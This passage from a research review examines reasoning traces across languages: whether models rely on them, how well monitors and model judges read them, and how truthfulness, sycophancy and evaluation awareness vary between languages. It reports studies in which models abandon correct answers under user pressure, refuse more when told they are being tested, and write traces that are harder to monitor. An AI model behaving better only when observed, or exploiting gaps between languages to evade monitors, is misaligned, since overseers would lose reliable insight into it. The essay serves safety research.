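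But similarity is symmetric, so a resemblance between German and English states doesn't single out English. High-resource languages might also be similar because the model represents all of them well. The results fit the view, supported by patching experiments, that languages share concepts that lean towards English, but the study did not intervene on the hidden states, so it doesn't show that English plays a special part in reaching the answer.

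### Do the studies conflict?

Zhao and colleagues report more reliance outside English on maths problems, while Resck and colleagues find no clear rise on reasoning questions as resource level falls. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Resck and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Reasoning models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters |
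| Reasoning questions | Multiple-choice mathematics and logic | School maths with a number as the answer |
| Mistake | One word anywhere in the trace | One number in the last sentence |
| Main measure | Probability of the original answer | Accuracy and repeated errors |
| Comparison | Trend with resource level | Each language |

Differences in model size may explain much of the disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' results, English stands out most clearly in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter model behaved much the same in English as in several other languages. Resck and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. A larger model may be able to solve easy problems in English without its trace but still need the trace in other languages.

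Whether a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer also depends on the kind of mistake. Replacing a word with its opposite may leave the equations in a maths trace intact, so a model can still reach the right result. A wrong number in the last sentence is prominent, and the model can easily copy it into its answer.

Trace length is a less likely explanation. In the latent reasoning study, R1-Qwen-14B averaged 11 sentences on English MGSM problems and 33 on Swahili ones. One wrong word might matter less in a longer trace, but Resck and colleagues' results hardly changed when they compared traces of similar length. Zhao and colleagues always placed the wrong number at the end, where the length of the preceding trace should matter less. Length could matter more when researchers remove a third of the trace, because that removes more sentences in Swahili.

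The two studies also agree on some points, though this is hard to see from their measures. Resck and colleagues found that inserted mistakes changed more reasoning answers in lower-resource languages, even though the average drop stayed flat. Neither study found consistently greater reliance on maths traces outside English when the researchers shortened them. The studies therefore conflict mostly on inserted errors, possibly because they used different models and mistakes.

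A direct test would give both kinds of mistake to the same models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on problems that each model solves in both languages. Recording both the final answer and the probability of the original answer would show whether the result depends on the measure. Until someone runs this test, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models rely more on their reasoning in lower-resource languages.

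### Reliance without disclosure

Even when a model relies heavily on its trace, the trace may leave out what led to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava showed with hints in English. They also found that tests of reliance can disagree. In one test, they replaced the trace with dots. In another, they changed the model's parameters to make it unlearn a reasoning step, then checked whether its answer without a trace changed. Gemma-3-4B seemed to rely on its traces more in the first test than in the second, and Llama-3.2-3B less. Resck and colleagues altered only the text, so the unlearning test might give a different comparison between languages.

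A trace can also support its answer convincingly without having affected it. Yazdani and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks* that the language of the prompt affected faithfulness scores less than the dataset or the type of model did. But a language model assigned those scores, and Resck and colleagues point out that such a judge can assess only whether a trace appears to support the answer, not whether the model used the trace.

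Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Resck and colleagues added hints to their prompts, so their results can't show whether a model that relies more on its trace in Yoruba also reveals more in that trace about what influenced its answer.

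## What a reader or monitor learns from reasoning in another language

A monitor is a person or model that reads reasoning traces to look for mistakes or signs of misbehaviour. A trace is worth reading if the model relies on it, but the trace must also contain the reasoning that matters. The monitor must understand the trace and judge the same content the same way in every language.

### The same answer with different steps

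In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared what models write when they answer the same question correctly in two languages. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered academic multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions that need everyday knowledge, and quantitative science. Each question appeared in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, giving 21 language pairs. The language of the trace changed with the language of the question.

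The researchers split each trace into steps and used a language model to convert every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentence similarities run higher for some language pairs than others, so the researchers rescaled the scores for each pair. A score of 0 is typical of sentences from unrelated questions, and 1 of a sentence and its translation. This gave a score $A_{ij}$ for how well step $i$ of one trace matches step $j$ of the other.

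Structural similarity, $S$, takes the best match for each step, averages these in both directions, and combines the two averages:

$$P = \frac{1}{t_a}\sum_i \max_j A_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{t_b}\sum_j \max_i A_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the numbers of steps in the two traces. Suppose an English trace states a formula, converts the units and calculates the result, while the Hindi trace leaves out the conversion. If the best matches are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 for the English steps and 0.9 and 0.8 for the Hindi ones, then $P$ is 0.67, $R$ is 0.85 and $S$ is 0.75.

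Order consistency, $\tau$, takes two steps from one trace and checks whether their matches come in the same order in the other:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{reversed}}{\text{same order} + \text{reversed} + \text{tied}}$$

If two English steps both match one Hindi step, they count as tied. This lowers $\tau$ even though the steps are in the same order, so a low $\tau$ can mean that one trace merges steps. The third measure, overall similarity or $H$, compares the two responses as a whole.

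Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, $H$ was 0.77 to 0.86, $S$ was 0.50 to 0.63 and $\tau$ was 0.31 to 0.47. $H$ and $S$ are on different scales, so comparing their ranks is more informative than comparing their values. Of the response pairs in the top quarter for $H$, 52% to 67% were outside the top quarter for $S$. The figure would be 75% if the two measures were unrelated, so overall similarity is a poor guide to whether the steps match.

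Sun and colleagues then reworded the English questions to see how much traces differ within one language. $H$ and $S$ still mismatched in 41% to 60% of cases, compared with 51% to 65% across languages in the same test, so the mismatch comes mostly from the measures. But the steps did differ more across languages. For 272 of 337 questions, $S$ was higher between two English traces than it was, on average, between the English trace and its counterparts in other languages. The average difference was 0.09, of which the rescaling could account for at most 0.024. This test covered two models, with one rewording per question, and did not measure how much traces vary when a model gets the same prompt twice.

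Bilingual readers also rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces, all from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how their ratings correlated with each measure.

| Measure | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity, $S$ | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order consistency, $\tau$ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overall similarity, $H$ | −0.07 | 0.03 |

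The readers cited missing content, level of detail and the order of steps more than wording. They agreed with each other only moderately, and the samples are small, but the results suggest that $S$ and $\tau$ detect differences that people notice.

A low $S$ is only a weak warning of an error. In a separate analysis of English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, 225 pairs shared a wrong answer and 11,176 shared the right one. The quarter with the lowest $S$ contained 44% of the wrong pairs. About 3.5% of the pairs in that quarter were wrong, compared with 2% overall. Much of this difference arises because traces diverge more on hard questions, where shared errors are also more common.

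### Why different traces need not mean different computation

A model might work out that 15 × 12 is 180 before it writes anything, then explain the result as 150 + 30 in English and as 120 + 60 in Hindi because its training text presents the method differently in the two languages. The traces would differ even though the same computation produced both answers. The patching experiments make this plausible, since they suggest that models share concepts across languages and determine the wording in later layers. A model might also recall an answer in English and calculate it in Hindi, yet write matching steps in both.

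However, a trace can also be part of the computation. When a model relies on its trace, each step it writes becomes input for the next, so writing different steps can change the computation. Telling these cases apart requires altering the trace or the model's internal states, and Sun and colleagues did neither. They make no claim about internal computation, and their results concern only what readers see. For example, a Hindi speaker checking a solution may be unable to verify a unit conversion that an English speaker can see.

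### Are English explanations more convincing but less faithful?

Companies often want explanations in English for their staff, whatever language the customer used. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, describe a customer who reports in Hindi that money has left their account but not reached the recipient. A model summarizes this in English as just a failed transaction.

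The experiment keeps the input fixed and changes the language of the explanation. The model gives a label, then copies words from the input as evidence, then explains its decision. Because the explanation comes after the label, it is not a reasoning trace and cannot have influenced the label.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali translations of three datasets. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in FEVER to check a claim against a passage, and in HateXplain to identify hate speech. If $f(x)$ is the label for input $x$ and $E$ is the cited evidence, the two measures of faithfulness are

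$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \text{share of cases where } f(x \text{ without } E) \neq f(x)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \text{share of cases where } f(E \text{ alone}) = f(x)$$

Evidence that drives the decision should score well on both. A third measure, span agreement, is the overlap between the model's evidence and the words human annotators marked. The table shows the average change when the explanation was in English instead of the language of the input.

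| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| HateXplain | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of dataset, language and model, and the drop was statistically significant in 19. The largest drop was for Qwen on Hindi claims in FEVER, from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 in any combination, so the models understood the inputs about equally well. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

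In one Hindi example, the premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model had to decide whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and her taking the umbrella, and masking those words changed the label, but its English explanation cited only the rain, and the label stayed the same when that was masked.

Banerjee and colleagues interpret lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency together as a sign that the model is justifying its decision after the fact. But the two measures are almost mirror images in the results, so the second adds little independent evidence. When Qwen explained its verdicts on Chinese claims in Chinese, masking the evidence changed the label 93% of the time, while the evidence alone preserved it only 12% of the time. This could happen if masking almost any words changes the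 label. Asking for an English explanation might then make the label less sensitive to any masking, as well as changing which words the model cites. Masking the same number of random words in each condition would help separate these effects.

The evidence that English explanations are more convincing is weaker. Span agreement rose in 12 of the 16 combinations on e-SNLI and FEVER, but in only four of eight on HateXplain. The average gain was tiny on FEVER, and there was no average gain on HateXplain. In a sample rated by bilingual readers, explanations with higher span agreement also tended to seem more convincing (a correlation of 0.67), which indirectly suggests that English explanations were more convincing on e-SNLI.

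### Should a trace match the language of the prompt?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose using a language model to score a reasoning trace on two scales from 0 to 4, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer. The researchers score only correct answers to hard questions, because a model may not need its trace to answer easy ones.

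A trace written entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, the same score as gibberish. In an example from the scoring instructions, a model answers an English question about a triangle with a complete solution in German. The trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues assume that the first person to monitor a trace is the one who wrote the prompt, and that this person has no translation tools. They also think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models that reason mainly in a language other than the prompt's, and suggest that a later version could accept any widely used language.

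Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to 99.9% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The scores are weak evidence about other languages, because most of the questions came from English benchmarks. The rule mattered mainly when DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

For users of many other languages, models normally reason in a different language from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's traces for Swahili questions were almost never in Swahili. Most of those traces would score at or near 0, even if a safety team could read every word. Forcing the model to think in Swahili would raise the score but cut its accuracy by about half. It would also make the traces harder to read for a team that knows only English.

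Performance may drop less in languages with more training text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes models trained to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance.

The rule does protect users who can't read English, since they can't check an English trace. An English trace can also mislead people who do read it. In a maths problem used as an example in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, someone sends two letters to each of several people, but the model, reasoning in English, takes this to mean two letters in total. A monitor who saw only the trace could find the reasoning sound and miss that the model had solved the wrong problem.

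A single legibility score can't serve both the user and the developer's staff. The developer could keep the useful parts of the rule by scoring the trace separately for each and recording changes of language as a third measure. English reasoning about a Swahili question would then count as illegible to a user who reads only Swahili but legible to English-speaking staff.

### Do model judges treat every language alike?

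People can't read every trace, so developers also use models as monitors. Most research on how consistent these models are across languages tests how they judge answers, and they may judge traces differently.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judge models the same responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were general models that rated responses from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. The other four were reward models, which give a numerical score and are often used in training. Both kinds tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. For reward models, the rank correlation between score and amount of text was −0.81. The general models received instructions in the language of the response, which could have affected their scores, but the reward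 models received no instructions.

These judges could still tell better responses from worse ones within a language. One reward model picked the better of two responses 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Yet with the same cut-off score, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. As with confidence, scores can rank responses well within each language without being comparable across languages. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score could therefore miss more problems in some languages than in others.

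Other measures can make judges seem less consistent than they are. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. But every answer in that study was a reference answer, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of them. If a judge accepts 97% in each of two languages, its verdicts would match 94.2% of the time by chance. If they actually match 96% of the time, then

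$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 0.3 can thus occur even when very few verdicts change.

Some changes also reflect general instability. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translating the material into Chinese changed 14.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences, while swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 13.6%. But all four judges were less accurate in Chinese, by 2.7 to 6 percentage points.

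Changing the language of the judge's instructions is not a reliable solution. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that, across four judges and 27 languages, instructions in the language of the text raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges' accuracy in comparing an English answer with one in another language depended strongly on the region the other language comes from. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource uses of LLM judges and found that they often relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much.

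There is much less evidence about judges that read traces. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) used GPT-4o to label the role of each step in traces in several languages, but people checked only two traces per language. Sun and colleagues also had a model rate the trace pairs that their bilingual readers had rated. Its ratings matched the readers' less closely than $S$ did, and it never rated a pair as substantially different.

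No published study appears to have tested a monitor on the same traces in several languages. Researchers could do this by translating traces with and without known problems, then comparing the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates in each language.

Developers report little about this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has a section on unexpected language switching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because they are less likely to include incriminating information. The card's safety overview reports this for the model as a whole and does not compare languages.

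## Truthfulness, sycophancy and behaviour under testing across languages

Most tests of a model's honesty use only its answers, not its reasoning trace. They measure at least three things. Truthfulness is whether an answer is true. Resistance to sycophancy is whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user disagrees with it. Consistency under testing is whether a model behaves the same when it has reason to suspect a test. For example, a model that wrongly says an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms, and keeps that answer whenever a user disagrees, is untruthful but not sycophantic.

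None of the three measures shows an intent to deceive. A wrong answer may repeat a misconception from the training text, and a changed answer may reflect uncertain knowledge. To establish deception, researchers would need to show that the model had the right answer and gave a false one for a purpose. The truth probes described earlier could at most show that the model had the right answer. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) does classify responses to software tasks as deceptive. Its overall rates of "active deception" were 57.1% with Chinese prompts and 58.8% with English ones, although some models differed widely between the two languages.

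### True answers in five languages

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) used professional translations of it into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The translations keep the many questions about American law and culture, so every version covers the same facts. The researchers tested 12 open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, half of them assistants and half base models, which have had no alignment training.

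Human graders read answers from four of the models to 100 questions in each language. The table shows the share they judged truthful.

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, assistant | 73% | 73% | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | 67% | 70% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 67% | 61% | 63% | 51% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 36% | 58% | 58% | 60% | 54% |

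Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than they expected. This fits Gemma, but the small Llama assistant was only half as truthful in Basque as in English. On the full set, the six assistants averaged 76.5% in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque, as scored by a judge model. The gaps are smaller when the average includes the base models, which scored lowest in Basque (42.1% on average) but scored lower in English (46.3%) than in Spanish, Catalan or Galician (50.0% to 54.1%).

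The base models' results are misleading because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, on the grounds that it asserts nothing false. The prompt even contained an example of this reply, to a question about the square root of a banana. Graders found that 33% of the Llama base model's Spanish answers were uninformative, compared with 2% of its English ones. If every uninformative answer counted as truthful, then

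$$\text{truthful and informative} = \text{truthful} - \text{uninformative}$$

Subtracting the uninformative answers gives 36 − 2 = 34% in English and 58 − 33 = 25% in Spanish, so the model scores higher in Spanish before the correction but lower after it. In Basque, 9% of answers were uninformative, and the corrected score of 45% is still higher than the English one. That result may not be typical, because it comes from one model and only 100 questions.

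The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the questions. The assistants' average scores on this version were within about a point of those on the professional translation, whereas Du and colleagues found that models did better on machine translations. Although the averages were stable, small changes in wording often changed individual answers. In each comparison, about 100 of the 817 answers received a different label, with changes in both directions.

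*KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino version of TruthfulQA, found a significant gap in truthfulness between English and Filipino among seven commercial models. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than for older models.

### What three studies count as sycophancy

Three studies from 2026 compare sycophancy across languages, but each measures something different.

| | March | June | October |
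|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 6 | 38 | 6 |
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Six open models, 7 to 24 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5.4 mini |
| Pressure | A friend's opinion | The user's opinion and a request to agree | A challenge to the model's answer |
| Sycophantic result | The model agrees | An agreeing reply is more probable than a disagreeing one | The model changes its answer |

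In March, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, 2026) told models that a friend held an opinion on abortion, atheism, feminism or climate change, and asked for the model's stance. They used 353 opinions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, while Claude agreed with 21% in Arabic and 3% in English. Gemini agreed with 43% in French, 35% in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese.

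Such a large difference between Spanish and Portuguese may come from the translations, since the Spanish example printed in the paper leaves out the question about the model's stance. A more basic problem is that agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the model might express the same view in Arabic if nobody had mentioned a friend. A better test would present each opinion and its opposite, since only a model that defers to people would agree with both.

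In June, Shah, Singh and colleagues (*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, 2026) used prompts in which the user states an opinion and asks the model to agree, for example that plants are mostly toxic to people. The models wrote nothing. The researchers supplied an agreeing reply and a disagreeing one, and calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in each:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln q_1 + \ln q_2 + \dots + \ln q_n}{n}$$

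Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $q_k$ is the probability the model assigns to token $k$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the reply. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher score. The table shows the share of such prompts. The last column covers Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the data used to train assistants.

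| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of alignment in languages with little data. Sarvam-M, a model trained for Indian languages, did not have a higher rate in the low-resource group, where most languages are Indian.

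However, many of the rates rise towards 50%, which would also happen if the models could not tell the replies apart. Suppose Qwen's preference in the last group were random on 80% of prompts and the same as in high-resource languages on the rest. Its rate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 26.3% = 45.3%, almost exactly the measured figure. Random choice can't explain rates above 50%, and on some dangerous topics several models exceeded 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the agreeing replies in the published examples repeat more of the user's words, and a model with a poor grasp of Khmer might favour them only because repeated words are easier to predict. Scoring the same two replies after a neutral question would show how much the user's opinion affects the model's preference.

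The study also links sycophancy to the number of tokens a model needs per word. It defines a word as text between spaces, but Burmese, Khmer and Lao text doesn't normally have spaces between words. This raises the count for three of the five languages in the last group, however well the tokenizer handles them.

Cultural content can affect sycophancy more than language does. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026), four small models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic on 50 Hindi prompts adapted to Indian settings than on matching English ones. For the one model also tested on literal translations, translation added 2 points (one prompt) and cultural adaptation added another 14 (seven prompts).

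### Giving up right and wrong answers

The October study, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026), first checks whether the model knows the answer. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from a multilingual version of MMLU, in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers then challenged the answer in the same language in four ways:

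- **Authority:** the user says the answer is incorrect and asks the model to reconsider.
- **Peers:** the user says most people disagree.
- **Doubt:** the user doesn't think the answer is right and asks if the model is sure.
- **Emotion:** the user adds that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered.

None of the four challenges includes an alternative answer. Pokharel and Agrawal call it "true sycophancy" when a model abandons a correct answer. The table compares averages over the challenges for English and Japanese.

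| Model | Questions | Accuracy, English | Right answers abandoned, English | Accuracy, Japanese | Right answers abandoned, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 56% | 51% | 37% | 47% |
| | MMLU | 63% | 68% | 44% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 70% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| | MMLU | 73% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TruthfulQA | 79% | 26% | 76% | 23% |
| | MMLU | 84% | 25% | 78% | 30% |

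Qwen was most accurate in English but also abandoned the most right answers there. Across the six languages, all three models tended to abandon more right answers in the languages where they were more accurate. But six languages is a small sample, and a more careful statistical analysis found a clear link in only one of the six combinations of model and test.

Within a language, knowing the right answer does seem to help models stick to it. The published totals imply that models abandoned 21% to 64% of their right answers and 64% to 85% of their wrong ones, depending on the model and test. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models abandon their first answer more often when it is wrong.

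Differences in accuracy between languages can distort any comparison of sycophancy that counts every change of answer. Suppose a model under pressure abandons 25% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones in every language. If it is 80% accurate in English and 50% accurate in Swahili, it will change 33% of its English answers and 45% of its Swahili answers, even though it is no more likely to yield to pressure in Swahili when accuracy is taken into account.

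When a challenge led a model to abandon a wrong answer, the new answer was right between 40% and 45% of the time. Choosing at random among the three remaining options of an MMLU question would give the right answer a third of the time, so the challenges may have led to little more than a new guess.

Some of the right answers were probably guesses too. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random among four options, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. For Llama's 44% on MMLU in Japanese, $k$ is about 25%, so roughly two in five of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Abandoning a lucky guess isn't evidence that the model set aside knowledge to agree with the user.

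### Pressure or instability?

A model might also change its answer if the user simply asked again. Pokharel and Agrawal separate sycophancy from lack of knowledge, but not from this general instability, because they describe no condition with a neutral second request. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the missing control. They replay the same question and answer with and without the user's challenge, which allows them to calculate

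$$\text{effect of pressure} = \text{changes with the challenge} - \text{changes without it}$$

When challenged, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct TruthfulQA answers in English and 10% in Japanese. If a neutral request led it to abandon a hypothetical 40% and 5%, the effect of pressure would be 24 points in English and 5 in Japanese, and the gap between the languages would shrink from 54 points to 19. Each challenge also had only one translation per language, so the Japanese versions may just have been less forceful.

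The October results don't overturn the June study's finding that sycophancy rises in languages with little data, because all six of the October languages have plenty of data and the two studies measure different behaviour. Huang and Zhang found that how models rank when a challenge asserts the opposite answer is almost unrelated to how they rank when it only expresses doubt. The October study shows that we can't tell from agreement rates alone whether a model defers more in a given language or just knows less, and this applies to the June results too. The March results are harder to reinterpret this way, since many of the opinions had no right answer.

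### Telling a model that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that behaves better during tests will seem safer than it is. In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*) studied evaluation awareness in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English.

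They took 199 harmful requests in English and had Claude Opus translate them, so that every request existed in all six languages. Another 200 harmless requests came from an existing parallel collection. Before each request, the researchers placed a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, followed by one of five endings:

- nothing more
- a note that the provider logs responses to improve its product
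- a note that a safety team reviews the logs for compliance with usage policies
- a note that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation, in which unsafe responses count as failures
- a tag in the style of computer metadata that identifies a safety test

The notes were in the language of the request, but the tag was always in English. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each response was a refusal without seeing which ending the prompt had. The main measure of the compliance gap is

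$$\text{gap} = \text{refusals with the explicit test note} - \text{refusals with no note}$$

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused, first without a note and then with the explicit one.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 → 88% | 80 → 92% | 76 → 91% | 75 → 88% | 92 → 94% | 93 → 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81 → 92% | 76 → 89% | 70 → 89% | 65 → 88% | 67 → 86% | 64 → 89% |
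| Qwen2.5-72B | 76 → 84% | 79 → 87% | 78 → 94% | 60 → 78% | 64 → 85% | 66 → 88% |
| Sarvam-M | 82 → 89% | 80 → 93% | 80 → 94% | 80 → 88% | 77 → 88% | 78 → 89% |

Refusals rose in all 24 combinations, by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Gemma was the only model whose refusals rose most in English. It already refused more than 90% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada, so there was little room for an increase.

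Greater room to improve doesn't fully explain the larger gain in Kannada, though. The note reduced the number of harmful requests Qwen3 complied with by 55% in English and 69% in Kannada. Developers who openly label a test can therefore miss a gap between languages. Qwen3's refusal rate for harmful requests was 17 points lower in Kannada than in English without the note, but less than 3 points lower with it.

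The test note also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Their refusal rate on these requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. Sarvam-M seems to have become more cautious in general, since its odds of refusing roughly doubled for both kinds of request.

### Recognising a test or following a hint

The explicit note tells the model it is being tested, so the study measures how the model reacts to that information, not whether it would recognise the test by itself. The note also says that unsafe responses are failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse. A model could follow that hint without planning to behave differently when unobserved.

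Neither of the two notes about logging mentions a test, and only one mentions a safety team. That one led to more refusals in all 24 combinations, by 4.6 points on average. But it also mentions usage policies, so it may have worked by reminding the model of the rules. A note that mentioned the policies without any logging or review would help to separate the two explanations.

An English warning tag was enough to increase refusals of harmful requests in other languages. When the published rates are averaged, the tag raised refusals by 9.3 points in the Indian languages and 7.5 in English. In most other conditions, the request and the note changed language together, so their effects can't be separated. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) has a more serious version of this problem. It compares a formal Urdu header that asks for step-by-step reasoning with a casual English one that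 asks only for the answer, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of the test cue.

The judge was least reliable in Telugu. A native speaker reviewed 320 of its labels and rejected 68, and in every case the judge had labelled a response a refusal when the reviewer considered it compliance. Refusal rates in Telugu are therefore probably lower than the table shows. Four requests accounted for 46 of these errors. If the judge made the same mistakes with and without the note, the difference in refusal rates between the two conditions would be largely unaffected.

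### Does the thinking language matter?

Almost all of these results concern the language of the prompt. The truthfulness and March studies translated the whole prompt without controlling how the model reasoned, and the June study used no generated text. Garg and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3 and Sarvam-M.

Only the October sycophancy study varied the requested thinking language. In one condition, Pokharel and Agrawal asked models under pressure, in the language of the question, to reason for two or three sentences. In another, they asked for the same amount of reasoning in English. The table shows how much each request reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned.

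| Model | Questions | Reasoning requested in the question's language | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | −22.0 points | −22.6 points |
| | MMLU | −28.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | −24.9 | −26.7 |
| | MMLU | −32.9 | −34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TruthfulQA | −14.7 | −18.2 |
| | MMLU | −13.2 | −16.4 |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning at all, and reasoning in English added at most 3.5 points. The averages include English questions, for which both conditions request English reasoning, so they slightly understate any difference. The second instruction was in English, and the study doesn't report which language the models reasoned in. English reasoning also raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on MMLU from 79.5% to 87.8% when users applied no pressure, so some of the advantage of English may come from better answers rather than greater resistance to the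 user.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) studies a different kind of decision and separates the two languages more cleanly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country in a board game. The country was already winning and could launch nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. Each condition had 30 runs.

| Prompt | Reasoning requested in English | Reasoning requested in Japanese |
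|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Changing the requested reasoning language had a much larger effect than changing the prompt language. Li, Kang and De Bie also found that the reasoning language mattered more in their study of moral dilemmas. But the instruction itself had a strong effect, since the model launched in 93% of English runs when told to reason in English and in 40% when given no such instruction.

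The same design would work for sycophancy. Researchers could keep the question and the challenge in Japanese, use a prefix to make the model reason in Japanese or English, and repeat both conditions without the challenge. The difference between the challenge's effect when the model reasons in Japanese and its effect when the model reasons in English would measure what the thinking language contributes. Researchers could also replace the challenges with test notes and compare how often the model mentions the test in its Japanese and English traces.
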